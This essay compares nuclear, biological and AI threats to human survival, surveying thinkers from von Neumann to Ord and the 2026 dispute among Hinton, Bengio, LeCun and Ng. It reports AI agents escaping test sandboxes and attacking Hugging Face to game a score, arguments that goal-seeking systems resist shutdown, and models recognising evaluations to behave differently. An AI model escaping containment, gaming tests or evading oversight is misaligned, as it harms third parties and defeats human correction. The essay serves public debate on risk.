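In 1955 *Fortune* magazine asked prominent Americans to describe the country in 1980. According to The Free Press, the series was called "The Fabulous Future", and one article did not fit its mood. That article, John von Neumann's *Can we survive technology?* (1955), described a "rapidly maturing crisis". Von Neumann, a mathematician who had worked on both nuclear weapons and early computers, was then a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission.

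He thought the crisis came from the planet's limited size. Since the eighteenth century, industry had always found new territory to expand into, which had eased the tensions it created. By 1955 some technologies had effects on the scale of the whole Earth, and there was no room left to expand. Nuclear weapons were only the most extreme case so far.

Von Neumann wanted governments to deal with the nuclear danger first, but he expected possibilities "even more awful" to follow it. His example was deliberate climate control. He wrote that if the dust from the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa had stayed aloft for fifteen years instead of about three, it might have cooled the world by six degrees, and that the last ice age was only fifteen degrees colder than his own time. A country could melt polar ice by spreading a thin coloured layer over it, for roughly what the railways had cost to build. He was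 sure states would exploit such methods once they had them.

He also expected rapid progress in automation, which he counted among the useful technologies that people could turn to destruction. He did not suggest that machines might act on their own, although he had lectured in the 1940s on machines that build copies of themselves. He did not discuss biological weapons.

Von Neumann would have had little use for a ranking, because he thought the danger lay in technological power itself. He argued that banning the worst invention would fail, since useful and harmful techniques are too closely linked to separate and military secrets last perhaps half a decade. He warned that most first guesses about the effects of new technology turn out wrong, and one of his own did. He thought scientists would soon be able to predict the results of intervening in the climate, but Fabius Maximus' *One of humanity's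 greatest minds shows us the 21st century* (2018), an annotated reprint of the essay, points out that they were still far from being able to do so six decades later.

### Lederberg and Rees: how many people could do it

Joshua Lederberg won a Nobel Prize in 1958 for his work on the genetics of bacteria, and he feared that weapons makers would use that work. On 2 December 1969 he gave a committee of the US Congress a statement that compared germ weapons with nuclear ones. Lederberg (1969) argued in *Biological Warfare and the Extinction of Man* that nuclear weapons need the most advanced industry, so a few great powers had kept them to themselves for long enough to build a system of deterrence. He predicted that germ power "will work just the other way."

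He called the chance of a major strategic germ attack between the great powers "essentially negligible" because nuclear weapons deterred it. He feared that small states and insurgent groups would learn the methods from great-power laboratories, and that a germ would escape by accident. He expected any secret to leak within five to ten years. He said that for a country with nuclear weapons, continuing to develop germ weapons was like arranging to sell hydrogen bombs at the supermarket.

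Lederberg's second reason was that nobody could predict what a germ weapon would do. An engineer can calculate a warhead's destruction from the energy it releases, but no such rule exists for an epidemic, and no one can run a test on a large population. In a fuller version of the statement in *Technology and Peace*, Lederberg (1971) added that contagion made biological warfare a "unique peril", unlike chemical weapons.

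Lederberg took the argument to the disarmament conference in Geneva in August 1970. In *Biological Warfare*, he argued that germ weapons differed from all others because they threatened every human being, including people with no part in the conflict. He predicted that chemists would build small viruses from scratch within ten years, and that genetic manipulation could produce agents against which there was no credible defence. The first prediction came true later than he expected, when a team in New York announced in 2002 that it had assembled a poliovirus from chemicals.

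Despite the title of his 1969 statement, Lederberg never showed how a germ weapon could cause extinction. His main historical example was the Black Death, which killed about a third of Europe and which he traced to an attack with infected corpses. The figures he gave a Senate committee on 24 August 2001 were much smaller. *Testimony of Joshua Lederberg, Ph.D* (2002) gives about 1,000 casualties for an attack by complete amateurs, and 10 to 100 times as many for one by a terrorist group with up to a million dollars. He still called biological warfare "probably the most perplexing and gravest security challenge we face". But he added that doctors have hours or days to treat people after a germ attack, an advantage that victims of a nuclear bomb do not have, and that antibiotics could protect most of those exposed to anthrax.

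Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, argued in his 2003 book *Our Final Century* that biotechnology would soon let a small group, or even one person, cause a disaster that had once required a state, whether by mistake or through terrorism. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, still need material that is hard to make and fairly easy to monitor.

The reasoning can be written as a formula. Suppose that *N* people are able to release a dangerous pathogen, and that each has the same small chance *q* of doing so in a given year, independently of the others. Then

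chance of at least one release in a year = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*

If *q* is one in 100,000, a figure made up for illustration, the yearly chance is about 0.009% with nine people and about 9.5% with ten thousand. By this reasoning, biology can be the greater danger even if each biologist is as careful as the head of a nuclear-armed state.

However, the formula counts releases, and most releases would not start a pandemic. People with the skill to start one also rarely want to. ÓhÉigeartaigh gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that wanted to kill everyone except its own few thousand members. It tried to make an anthrax weapon, but the attacks that succeeded were local and used nerve gas. The cult had money and trained scientists, so its failure suggests that germ weapons were harder to make in the 1990s than Lederberg had feared. Its failure is less reassuring about the future,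 because germ weapons keep getting cheaper and easier to make.

Rees is best known for his estimate that "our present civilization on earth" had, according to Aird, no better than a fifty-fifty chance of surviving the century. The estimate concerns civilisation, which could collapse while most people live, but people often repeat it as a 50% chance of human extinction. In his later books, Rees continued to emphasise small groups misusing biology and computer networks, and he seemed less troubled by the idea of an AI takeover.

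### Joy: technologies that copy themselves

Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, judged genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, as a group, more dangerous than the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century. He made the comparison in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), published in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. He used "nanotechnology" to mean mainly machines that build things molecule by molecule, and "robotics" to mean intelligent machines.

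His main reason was that the new technologies can reproduce. "A bomb is blown up only once", he wrote, but one robot or engineered organism can become many. He also thought knowledge alone would be enough to use the new technologies, whereas a nuclear weapon takes rare materials and closely guarded information, and the older germ and chemical weapons programmes took large facilities. Because companies were developing the new technologies for profit, governments could not keep them inside a few secure laboratories.

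Joy placed biological threats in both groups, with a plague made by one angry geneticist in the worse group and a state's germ-weapons programme in the other. He did not rank the three new technologies against each other, but he described a disaster that each could cause: an engineered plague, tiny machines that multiply until they have destroyed the biosphere, and robots that displace humans. He took the robot scenario from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared humans with the South American marsupials that died out after better-adapted mammals arrived from the north.

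Joy regarded nuclear weapons as an extinction threat, but one that governments knew how to remove. He thought cutting the world's arsenals to 100 weapons would be enough. ÓhÉigeartaigh puts the total in 2023 at about 12,500, down from a peak of over 70,000 in the 1980s.

The 30% risk of human extinction that Joy cites from John Leslie is misleading because Joy's essay doesn't mention that it covers five centuries. He set it beside a remark by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", and readers could easily assume both figures cover the same period.

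Kurzweil, whose forecasts had started Joy worrying, agreed with him about the dangers but not about the remedy. Joy wanted humanity to give up the most dangerous lines of research. Kurzweil answered that broad bans would drive the work underground and mostly hold back the responsible people who might build defences. He accepted narrower limits, such as those on tiny machines that could reproduce in the wild. He also pointed out that defenders had contained computer viruses, which copy themselves too, well enough for the internet to flourish.

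Joy had already considered computer viruses in his essay, and thought that at worst they disable a machine or a network, whereas a runaway organism does physical damage. He also doubted that defenders could keep up. Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, had proposed a kind of immune system for the whole biosphere, and Joy feared it would attack the biosphere itself. Joy and Kurzweil disagreed mainly about whether defences can improve as fast as the threats, and neither had a way to measure that.

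In a reply published the same year, John Seely Brown, the chief scientist at Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, accused Joy of looking at technology and forgetting the society around it. They argued that people do respond to new technology, since protests against genetically modified crops had just slowed an industry that had looked unstoppable. They thought nanotechnology existed mostly on paper. They also doubted that robots would come to think like people, because people learn to speak and reason by living among others.

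So far Brown and Duguid have been right about nanotechnology. Joy thought the breakthrough to molecular assemblers was likely within twenty years, and nobody has built one. Brown and Duguid were less convincing about machines. Language models have become very capable by learning from an enormous written record of human social life, without having a social life of their own.

Joy's claim that knowledge alone is enough fits biology better than AI. Only a few companies and states can afford the computing power to train a leading AI system, so training one resembles enriching uranium in that respect. But once a system exists, it is cheap to copy, and a stolen or published copy can spread as Joy feared.

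### Hawking, Musk and Gates

The physicist Stephen Hawking ranked the threats differently at different times. In October 2001, a month after the September 11 attacks, he told the *Daily Telegraph* that in the long term he worried more about biology than about nuclear weapons. His reason was close to Lederberg's. Nuclear weapons need large facilities, but someone in a small laboratory could create a deadly virus, on purpose or by mistake, and nobody can regulate every laboratory in the world.

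By December 2014 he was emphasising AI. He told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, because it could redesign itself ever faster and humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. Two months later, when asked which human failing he would most like to correct, he chose aggression and said a major nuclear war would end civilisation and perhaps humanity. *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, published in 2018 after his death, warns about superintelligent AI, but his answer to a question about the biggest threat to the planet mentions an asteroid first.

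Hawking's answers often depended on the question and on the news, so his remarks don form a steadily revised ranking. In autumn 2001, when he put viruses ahead of nuclear weapons, he was already warning that intelligent computers might take over. He was a cosmologist with no special knowledge of viruses or AI, and he gave reasons but no estimates for comparing the dangers. The 2001 interview comes closest to a true comparison, but it covers only biology and nuclear weapons.

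Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, has been more consistent. In August 2014 he wrote on Twitter that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and at a festival in Austin in March 2018 he called it far more dangerous. He complained that no public body supervised AI, although nobody would let private citizens build warheads as they pleased. He ranked AI this way because he believed people would struggle to control something much cleverer than themselves. Computer scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who know far more about the systems, have since voiced the same fear, while Yann LeCun rejects it. Musk also owns an AI company, so he has a business interest in how governments treat AI, although it isn't obvious which way that would push his ranking.

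Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, put disease first. In a 2015 talk he said that if anything killed more than ten million people in the next few decades, it would most likely be a highly infectious virus rather than a war. In 2017 he told a security conference in Munich that terrorists might use genetic engineering to make such a virus. He was also worried about AI. In January 2015 he wrote that he shared Elon Musk's concern about superintelligence and did not understand why some people were unconcerned. By 2023 he called the risks of AI real but manageable.

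Gates and Musk contradict each other less than their headlines suggest, because Gates was asking what would probably kill ten million people soon and Musk what might end human control for good. Ten million deaths, or about one person in 800, is the lower of ÓhÉigeartaigh's two thresholds for a global catastrophe. The World Health Organization later estimated that the Covid-19 pandemic led to about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, which supports Gates's answer but has little bearing on Musk's.

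### Ord's table as a yardstick

None of these people gave comparable probabilities for all three threats, but Toby Ord did in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. Ord is a philosopher, so his figures serve as a comparison, not as a scientist's ranking. They cover existential catastrophe within the next hundred years, which includes outcomes other than extinction.

| Cause | Ord's estimate for 2020–2120 |
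|---|---|
| AI that does not share human goals | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| All causes, including some not listed here | 1 in 6 |

Ord thus estimated the risk from AI to be three times that from engineered pandemics and a hundred times that from nuclear war. Asteroid impact, which came first in Hawking's last answer, is at the bottom of Ord's list.

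Ord has explained his figure for AI, one in ten, as the product of two guesses. He put the chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity within the century at about one in two, and the chance that humanity would not survive the transition at about one in five. A reader who is certain that such AI is coming, and accepts the rest of his reasoning, should therefore put the risk at one in five.

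Ord warned that his figures were neither objective nor precise, and meant them only to show the right order of magnitude. Other estimates in Aird's collection differ from his by much more than a factor of ten. James Fodor, who wrote a critique of the book, put the existential risk from unaligned AI at 0.05% over a century, 200 times lower than Ord's figure, though he considered only one route to disaster. He put the risk of extinction through an engineered pandemic at 0.0002%. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's 2017 estimate for biological warfare and terrorism comes to about 0.02% over a century if the yearly risk stays constant, more than 150 times lower than Ord's figure for engineered pandemics.

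Fodor, a critic of Ord, still ranked AI above engineered pandemics, although he estimated existential risk for one and extinction risk for the other. He also warned readers not to take his own numbers very seriously. He disagreed with Ord far more about the size of the dangers than about their order. Their agreement on the order is weak evidence, because Fodor was responding to Ord and used the same list of threats.

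Ord revisited the risks in a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen because the worst emission paths had become less likely, and that nuclear risk had risen, with war in Ukraine and signs of a new arms race. For pandemics and AI, he described developments in both directions. He discussed these changes in words and did not replace his 2020 table, so the "1 in 10" figure that people quote today predates ChatGPT.

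### Pinker's objection

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, thinks such tables do more harm than good. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018) he argued that there is no limit to the disasters people can imagine, and that imagining one vividly makes it feel likely. Putting a probability on it then makes a guess look like a measurement. He thought that the fear of an AI takeover confuses intelligence with a desire for power, and that would-be bioterrorists are rarer and less competent than Rees supposed. (Rees and Pinker made a public bet about this.)

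Pinker also thinks false alarms are dangerous. American fears of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union fed the nuclear arms race, and warnings about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction helped start a war in 2003. People who hear that the world is doomed in several ways may give up.

But Pinker also ranks the threats, though without numbers. He considers nuclear war a serious danger that governments should work to reduce, and an AI takeover largely a fantasy. Defenders of explicit estimates reply that money and attention are limited, so everyone who allocates them has to rank the dangers somehow, and that a written number at least gives critics a specific claim to dispute.

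They also address the lack of precedents. People can learn from car crashes because there are many of them, but no one would survive extinction to learn from it. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that any cause of human extinction would have to be extremely rare in history or unprecedented. Rees has similarly argued that people should not assume that unfamiliar events are improbable.

This counters the claim that a danger with no track record must be small, but it doesn't help anyone choose between estimates of one in ten and one in 2,000. Pinker's criticism holds on that point. When careful people differ by a factor of 200 about AI, and by a factor of thousands about engineered pandemics, the figures mostly reflect what each person believes. They are still useful for finding where two people disagree.

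### Which test puts which threat first

The arguments above rest on five tests. The table applies them to an engineered pathogen that spreads between people and to an AI system that has escaped human control.

| Threat | How many people could cause the disaster? | Does it spread by itself? | Can it act against us? | Would anyone survive? | What record exists? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | The leaders of nine states and some of their subordinates | No, though soot and fallout travel | No | Very probably | Two cities destroyed in 1945, decades of tests and false alarms |
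| Engineered pathogen | Small groups, perhaps individuals in future | Yes | It can evolve but not plan | Probably, in remote or sheltered places | Natural plagues, laboratory escapes and small attacks |
| AI beyond human control | A few companies and states, more if copies spread | It could copy itself to other computers | Yes | Depends on its goals and abilities | No disaster on this scale, only smaller incidents and tests |

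Someone who ranks the threats by how many people could cause a disaster will put biology first, as Lederberg and Rees did, and as Hawking did in 2001. AI might move up if leading systems became cheap to train or easy to steal. Nuclear weapons come last by this measure. Lederberg saw their concentration in a few hands as a source of stability, but von Neumann thought two such powerful rivals had little chance of a peaceful balance, and that more nuclear states would make things worse.

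Self-copying also makes biology a greater threat than AI, at least for now, because pathogens already spread without help, while an AI system needs suitable computers and electricity. A bomb cannot reproduce, as Joy rightly said, but reproduction alone doesn't make something deadly. Most organisms are harmless to humans, and a pathogen can run out of people to infect.

AI comes first on the third test, because only AI could notice a defence and plan a way around it. Musk's ranking and Hawking's later warnings are based on this worry. This ranking depends on AI systems having both the ability and a motive to work against people. Pinker denies that they will have the motive, and anyone who agrees with him has little reason to put AI first.

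Whether anyone would survive is the most important question for extinction, and the answers are the least certain. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports an estimate that epidemics brought by European colonists killed 90% of the indigenous people of the Americas. That is one of the worst death tolls known, and it still left survivors. Infectious disease contributed to only 3.7% of the species extinctions recorded between 1500 and 2008. Mirror bacteria might leave no survivors, since they could live in soil and water without human hosts. A superintelligent AI system might also leave none if it had a reason to look for survivors, though the RAND researchers found that hard to achieve.

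Nuclear weapons come first by a wide margin on the last test. Thousands of them exist, they have been used on cities, and crews are ready to launch them today. Someone who distrusts speculation will rank nuclear war highest, and von Neumann had a similar reason for wanting to deal with it before the dangers he expected later. But while a long record is evidence that a threat is real, it doesn't show that the threat is larger than the others.

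As with nuclear war, the risk of extinction depends on the chance that the disaster happens and the chance that it kills everyone if it does. The number of people who could cause a disaster affects only the first chance. Lederberg, Joy and Rees could be right about the spread of dangerous skills, and engineered pathogens might still be unlikely to cause extinction if the chance that they kill everyone is tiny. Musk's argument is mostly about the second chance, so it needs a separate case that people will build such an AI system and lose control of it. Self-copying raises both chances, which is why Joy gave it so much weight.

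## Computer scientists' dispute over AI as a threat to survival

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on the neural networks behind today's AI. Hinton and Bengio now warn that future systems could kill everyone. LeCun is not worried about that "at all" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). All three are leading experts, so expertise alone doesn't settle the dispute, which is about systems that nobody has built yet and how much today's systems reveal about them.

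### The warnings

Hinton gave his latest figure in a BBC television interview in September 2026. Asked by the presenter whether he saw a greater than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade, he replied that nobody knows how to estimate it, but that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026).

The presenter had taken the number from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic. Hubinger had just estimated the risk at more than 10% over the next decade and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligent systems. Hinton was reacting to Hubinger's figure, so the two estimates shouldn't count as independent.

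In December 2024 Hinton had given a 10% to 20% chance of extinction within thirty years. If the risk were the same every year, that would come to between 0.35% and 0.74% a year, while 10% in a decade comes to about 1%. His newer figure is thus the gloomier one, although it looks no higher. (The risk would hardly be constant in practice, since it depends on when superintelligence arrives.)

Hinton often cites biological and nuclear threats when he explains the danger of AI. In November he told Britain's Channel 4 News that a superintelligent system might create viruses like the one that causes Covid-19 or get into the systems that control nuclear weapons, as 24 Chasa's *Кръстникът на съвременния AI* reports. He doesn't think disaster is certain. In IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026), he says that people are "toast" unless developers make AI systems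 care about them as a mother cares about her child. Nobody has a reliable method for doing that.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described similar routes to the news agency AFP. He said an AI system that treated humans as obstacles might use robots to make and spread new pathogens, or persuade people to start a nuclear war, partly by hacking early-warning systems. But he said these fears do not concern current systems, and that over the next year or two he worries more about people misusing AI. Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*, which carried the AFP report, includes no probability estimate from him.

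Bengio gives none in his recent interviews either. In September he described the destruction of humanity as "one extreme" of what might happen once AI no longer needs people to act in the physical world (RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP*, 2026). By November he was comparing the stakes to those of a war. He said he expected things to go wrong sooner than he had expected before that summer's events (CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*).

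### The sceptics

LeCun, who left Meta to found AMI Labs, regards AI as another set of tools, no different in kind from earlier technological revolutions (TVN24, *"Nie zniszczy świata ani rynku pracy". Ekspert uspokaja*). In Seoul in October 2026, he called an AI takeover science fiction and said present systems aren't clever enough to control humanity (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

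Andrew Ng, who helped start the research group Google Brain, calls the extinction warnings "much more science fiction than science". He accepts that AI brings real dangers, including cyberattacks, and wants researchers to treat them as practical engineering problems (Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings 'More Science Fiction Than Science'*). He told a US Senate forum the same thing in 2023, according to Constantin (2026) in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*.

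In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, rejects the idea that humanity might be gone by 2030. He adds that AI is already doing harm and poses many real risks, and that constant talk of the end of the world makes it harder to deal with them. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute objects mainly to words such as "rogue" and "scheming", which she thinks make ordinary software failures sound like the acts of a person.

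Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, published the most developed case against the warnings in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change almost everything because factories and laws had to change first. Later that year they wrote an article with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. The two groups agreed that AI that could match people at everything would not be a normal technology if it came soon, but they still disagree about whether it will come soon.

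| Researcher | Outcome in question | Time span | Probability given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | AI kills all humans | Ten years | 10% is "not unreasonable" |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Ten years | More than 10% |
| Russell | Extinction caused by AI more advanced than today's | Not stated | None |
| Bengio | Destruction of humanity, as the extreme case | Longer term | None |
| LeCun | AI wipes out humanity | Not stated | None, but "zero concerns" |
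| Ng | AI wipes out humanity | Not stated | None, but calls the idea ridiculous |
| Marcus | AI kills all humans | By 2030 | None, but says it won't happen |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Catastrophe from misaligned AI | Not stated | None, because they think nobody can know |

Only two of these eight rows contain a number, and in both it is 10%. NDTV reports that more than 270 experts surveyed by the MIT AI Risk Initiative also settled on 10%, but for a quite different outcome, in which AI causes over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses within five years if nobody adds more safeguards. A million deaths is about one in 8,000 of the world's population, and a cyberattack that killed nobody could meet the financial condition.

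### Tool or agent

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, programs that can take a series of actions on their own. The agents ran in sandboxes, computing environments meant to be sealed off from the outside, but hundreds of them got out and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards that would have prevented the attack, according to the Los Angeles Times article *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026).

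Bengio thinks the incident shows that companies are now building AI systems with "their own goals", which conflict with what the developers intended (Yeni Şafak's *Canadian AI pioneer warns of human extinction threat*). LeCun told Forlini that the agents were doing exactly what people had asked, and that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". Mitchell also blames the engineers for failing to make the test safe.

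LeCun's account fits the agents' goal but not their methods. OpenAI had given them a test to do well on, and they looked for an advantage by breaking into the computers of another company, Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to do. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated in August and concluded that the agents had mostly wanted to find out how the test was scored.

This is the pattern that worries Hinton and Bengio. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) explain the usual reasoning that a system with almost any open-ended goal will do better if it keeps running and gathers resources, so it has a reason to resist people who would switch it off or take the resources back. The conflict comes from the steps towards the goal, so it can arise even if humans chose the goal. LeCun denies the danger by saying that the agents were only following instructions,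 but on this reasoning, following instructions can lead to it.

Ng compares AI to a hammer instead. If someone dents a wall with a hammer, he says, nobody blames the hammer, and companies shouldn't get away with saying "my rogue AI did it" (NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026)). He is right about responsibility, since OpenAI chose to run the test and switch off the safeguards. But deciding who is to blame doesn't settle what the system will do next. A hammer never tries to get around the person holding it, while a dangerous dog can act on its own and its owner is still responsible for it.

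The agent in this incident cheated to improve its score, which falls well short of the extinction scenario, where an agent plans for years to take power. Sceptics can also fairly say that better sandboxes would have stopped the attack. But it does weaken the claim that AI systems are ordinary tools that do only what their users have chosen.

### From clever software to physical power

An AI system that can break into computers would still need a way to kill eight billion people. Hinton says it wouldn't need to act in the physical world, because it could cause chaos just by talking to people and could design viruses for others to make. Like the critics of the RAND study, Russell thinks a system much cleverer than people might find methods they can't foresee, just as chimpanzees couldn't list the ways humans might wipe them out. He suggests it might even remove the oxygen from the atmosphere.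 The chimpanzee comparison doesn't help readers judge whether such methods exist.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an AI system's capability is different from its power, by which they mean its ability to change the world. They think AI systems will mostly have as much power as people give them. Before a hospital or electricity company lets an AI system make serious decisions, it will want to see the system do well at less important ones. Engineers can also monitor AI systems, give each one access only to what it needs, and install automatic cut-offs. LeCun adds that today's AI mostly reproduces what humans already know, except in mathematics and software, and doesn't understand the physical world well enough.

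The attack on Hugging Face poses a difficulty for Narayanan and Kapoor because the agents gained access to the website's systems through skill, without anyone granting it. However, they reached only digital systems. To make a virus, an AI system would also need laboratory equipment, materials and either robots or willing people, and the 2026 incidents don't show an AI system acquiring those against human wishes. One contributor to an *MIT Technology Review* discussion, summarised by Business Today, sees no realistic way for AI with present-day capabilities to kill everyone, a view of present-day systems that Russell would share.

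People may also hand over power to AI faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Growiec and Prettner point out that a firm which keeps slow human decision-makers can lose business to one that doesn't, and that this pressure may be strongest in war. The Los Angeles Times column, which is sceptical about extinction, says that the US military relied on AI to identify a target at the start of the Iran war, and that the target was a primary school. The bombing killed as many as 180 people. American commanders say that humans always make the final decision, but the case suggests that organisations don't always wait until AI has proved reliable on less serious tasks before using it for grave ones.

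### Whether warnings will come in time

Ng compares AI with aviation. Engineers can't control aeroplanes perfectly, but they have made them steadily safer by finding and fixing problems, and he thinks AI developers are now doing the same. LeCun told his audience in Seoul that AI improves gradually and in many separate fields, so a superhuman system cannot suddenly appear and take over.

Hinton also expects accidents that people can learn from. He likened the Hugging Face attack to the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and he expects an AI equivalent of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster soon. According to Khaama Press' *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of Major AI Crisis by 2027*, his examples are a cyberattack on the power supply or a failure that disrupts the financial system for a week. He thinks such a crisis might force governments to act, and that people might still keep control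 of AI if they make a serious effort.

So Hinton and Ng could both be right about the next few years. They disagree mainly over whether the small accidents will resemble the large one. A crashed aeroplane usually reveals a fault that could bring down others of the same design, and investigators survive to look for it. Growiec and Prettner argue that AI leaves no such room for trial and error. The first attempt that matters has to succeed, because people can no longer correct a misaligned system once it has control.

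This argument depends on systems behaving well for as long as people can still switch them off, and some evidence suggests they could do so. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, warned in February 2026 that models increasingly recognise when someone is studying them, which makes tests before release less reliable (Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026)). Bengio compares today's training methods to paying drivers for speed and then placing speed detectors along the road, so that drivers learn where the detectors are and slow down only there. His example also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's assurance that a system must first prove itself on less important work, because a system that recognised a trial might pass it and behave differently later.

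Events in 2026 have so far favoured Ng's view. The agents' attack came to light while the damage was limited, and he says that OpenAI and other companies now take the security of agents much more seriously. But the accident is weak evidence about systems that try to hide, because these agents did not. Capabilities may also grow faster than engineers can fix the problems they find. Bengio brought his expectations forward after seeing the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, and did so again after the Hugging Face incident.

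### Whether anyone can give a probability

Michael Vermeer, who led the RAND study of how AI might cause extinction, calls such forecasts "prophecies" because they all rely on assumptions nobody can test. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor in Canberra, told AFP that the forecasts were "absolutely unscientific".

In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the published percentages for the risk of human extinction through AI are only feelings expressed as numbers, and that governments shouldn't use them to set policy. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash by counting past crashes, and astronomers can calculate the risk of an asteroid impact from a tested theory. Estimates of human extinction through AI have neither past cases nor a tested theory to draw on.

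Hinton concedes most of this. He says nobody knows how to estimate the risk sensibly, but he thinks it would be "very foolish" to assume it is as low as 1% (NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*). It is hard to see how he can rule out 1% if nobody can estimate the risk.

LeCun and Ng have the same difficulty, because having "zero concerns" about extinction amounts to putting its probability at or near zero, and that figure needs evidence as much as 10% does. Marcus is in a stronger position, since a claim about what won't happen by 2030 depends less on unknown future systems. Narayanan and Kapoor are consistent in giving no figure, but they face the same reply as Pinker, that governments have to rank the dangers somehow.

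The lack of agreed numbers also helps to explain why the same events alarmed Bengio and left LeCun unmoved. The usual rule for updating a belief is

odds after the event = odds before it × how much likelier the event is if the belief is true

The Hugging Face attack can't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about what it is evidence of. Suppose, using invented figures, that the attack was three times as likely in a world where AI will escape human control as in one where it won't. Someone who had thought loss of control 10% likely would triple their odds from 1 to 9 to 3 to 9, which is 25%. Someone who had started at 1% would end at about 3%. But a person who believes, as LeCun does, that bad sandboxes would have produced the attack in either world should not change their estimate at all.

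### AI as a cause of the other two threats

Besides taking control or killing people itself, AI might make a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic more likely. It could do this without goals of its own, so someone who thinks of AI as a tool has as much reason as Hinton to worry about this risk.

The RAND researchers found that AI could not "at present" cause nuclear weapons to be used, because command systems have strict safeguards. They said this could change if armed forces built AI into the chain of decisions or if an AI system broke into those systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk*.

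*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes less direct routes. Automation leaves leaders less time to think in a crisis. Several governments have promised to keep people in charge of nuclear launches, but the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating them, and a country falling behind might be tempted to do the same. States may also fear that a rival's AI will learn to find their submarines and mobile missiles. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's attempt to find them, but the fear alone could make a government quicker to fire.

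On pandemics, RAND said in its report that AI could transform the design of pathogens, but it still expected humans to plan and carry out the attack. Anthropic says its systems blocked a request for help making the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus progressively more harmful. The company noted that such work can also lead to vaccines, so a developer can't easily tell from a request alone what the person intends.

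In these mixed cases, people can count the same deaths twice. The table divides human extinction into six routes and gives each an invented probability for one century. Humanity can die out only once, so the probabilities can be added, and they total 4.7%.

| Route to extinction | Invented chance | Heading, if one counts by cause | Heading, if one counts by weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system kills everyone by some new method | 1% | AI | AI |
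| An AI system releases a pathogen | 1% | AI | Biotechnology |
| People release a pathogen designed with AI | 2% | AI | Biotechnology |
| People release a pathogen designed without AI | 0.5% | Biotechnology | Biotechnology |
| AI helps to start a nuclear war | 0.1% | AI | Nuclear |
| A nuclear war starts without AI | 0.1% | Nuclear | Nuclear |

Counting by cause puts AI far ahead, at 4.1%, compared with 0.5% for biotechnology and 0.1% for nuclear war. For the same future, counting by weapon puts biotechnology far ahead, at 3.5%, compared with 1% for AI and 0.2% for nuclear war.

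A reader double counts by taking the AI figure from a computer scientist who counts by cause and the other two from a biologist and a physicist who count by weapon. The figures are then 4.1%, 3.5% and 0.2%, which add up to 7.8% instead of 4.7%. The extra 3.1% comes from counting each of the three mixed routes twice, once under AI and again under the weapon.

Growiec and Prettner avoid part of the problem by considering only takeover by AI, and they say that accidents and deliberate misuse would add to the risk. They also distinguish two meanings of p(doom), the informal name for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. In their usage, it typically means the chance of extinction this century, but it can also mean the chance of extinction if AI that can outperform people at all economically valuable work arrives. Most researchers who give a figure in an interview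 neither limit it to takeover nor distinguish between these meanings. Hinton, for example, names viruses as one way AI could kill everyone, so his 10% estimate presumably includes deaths that a biologist would list under engineered pathogens.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

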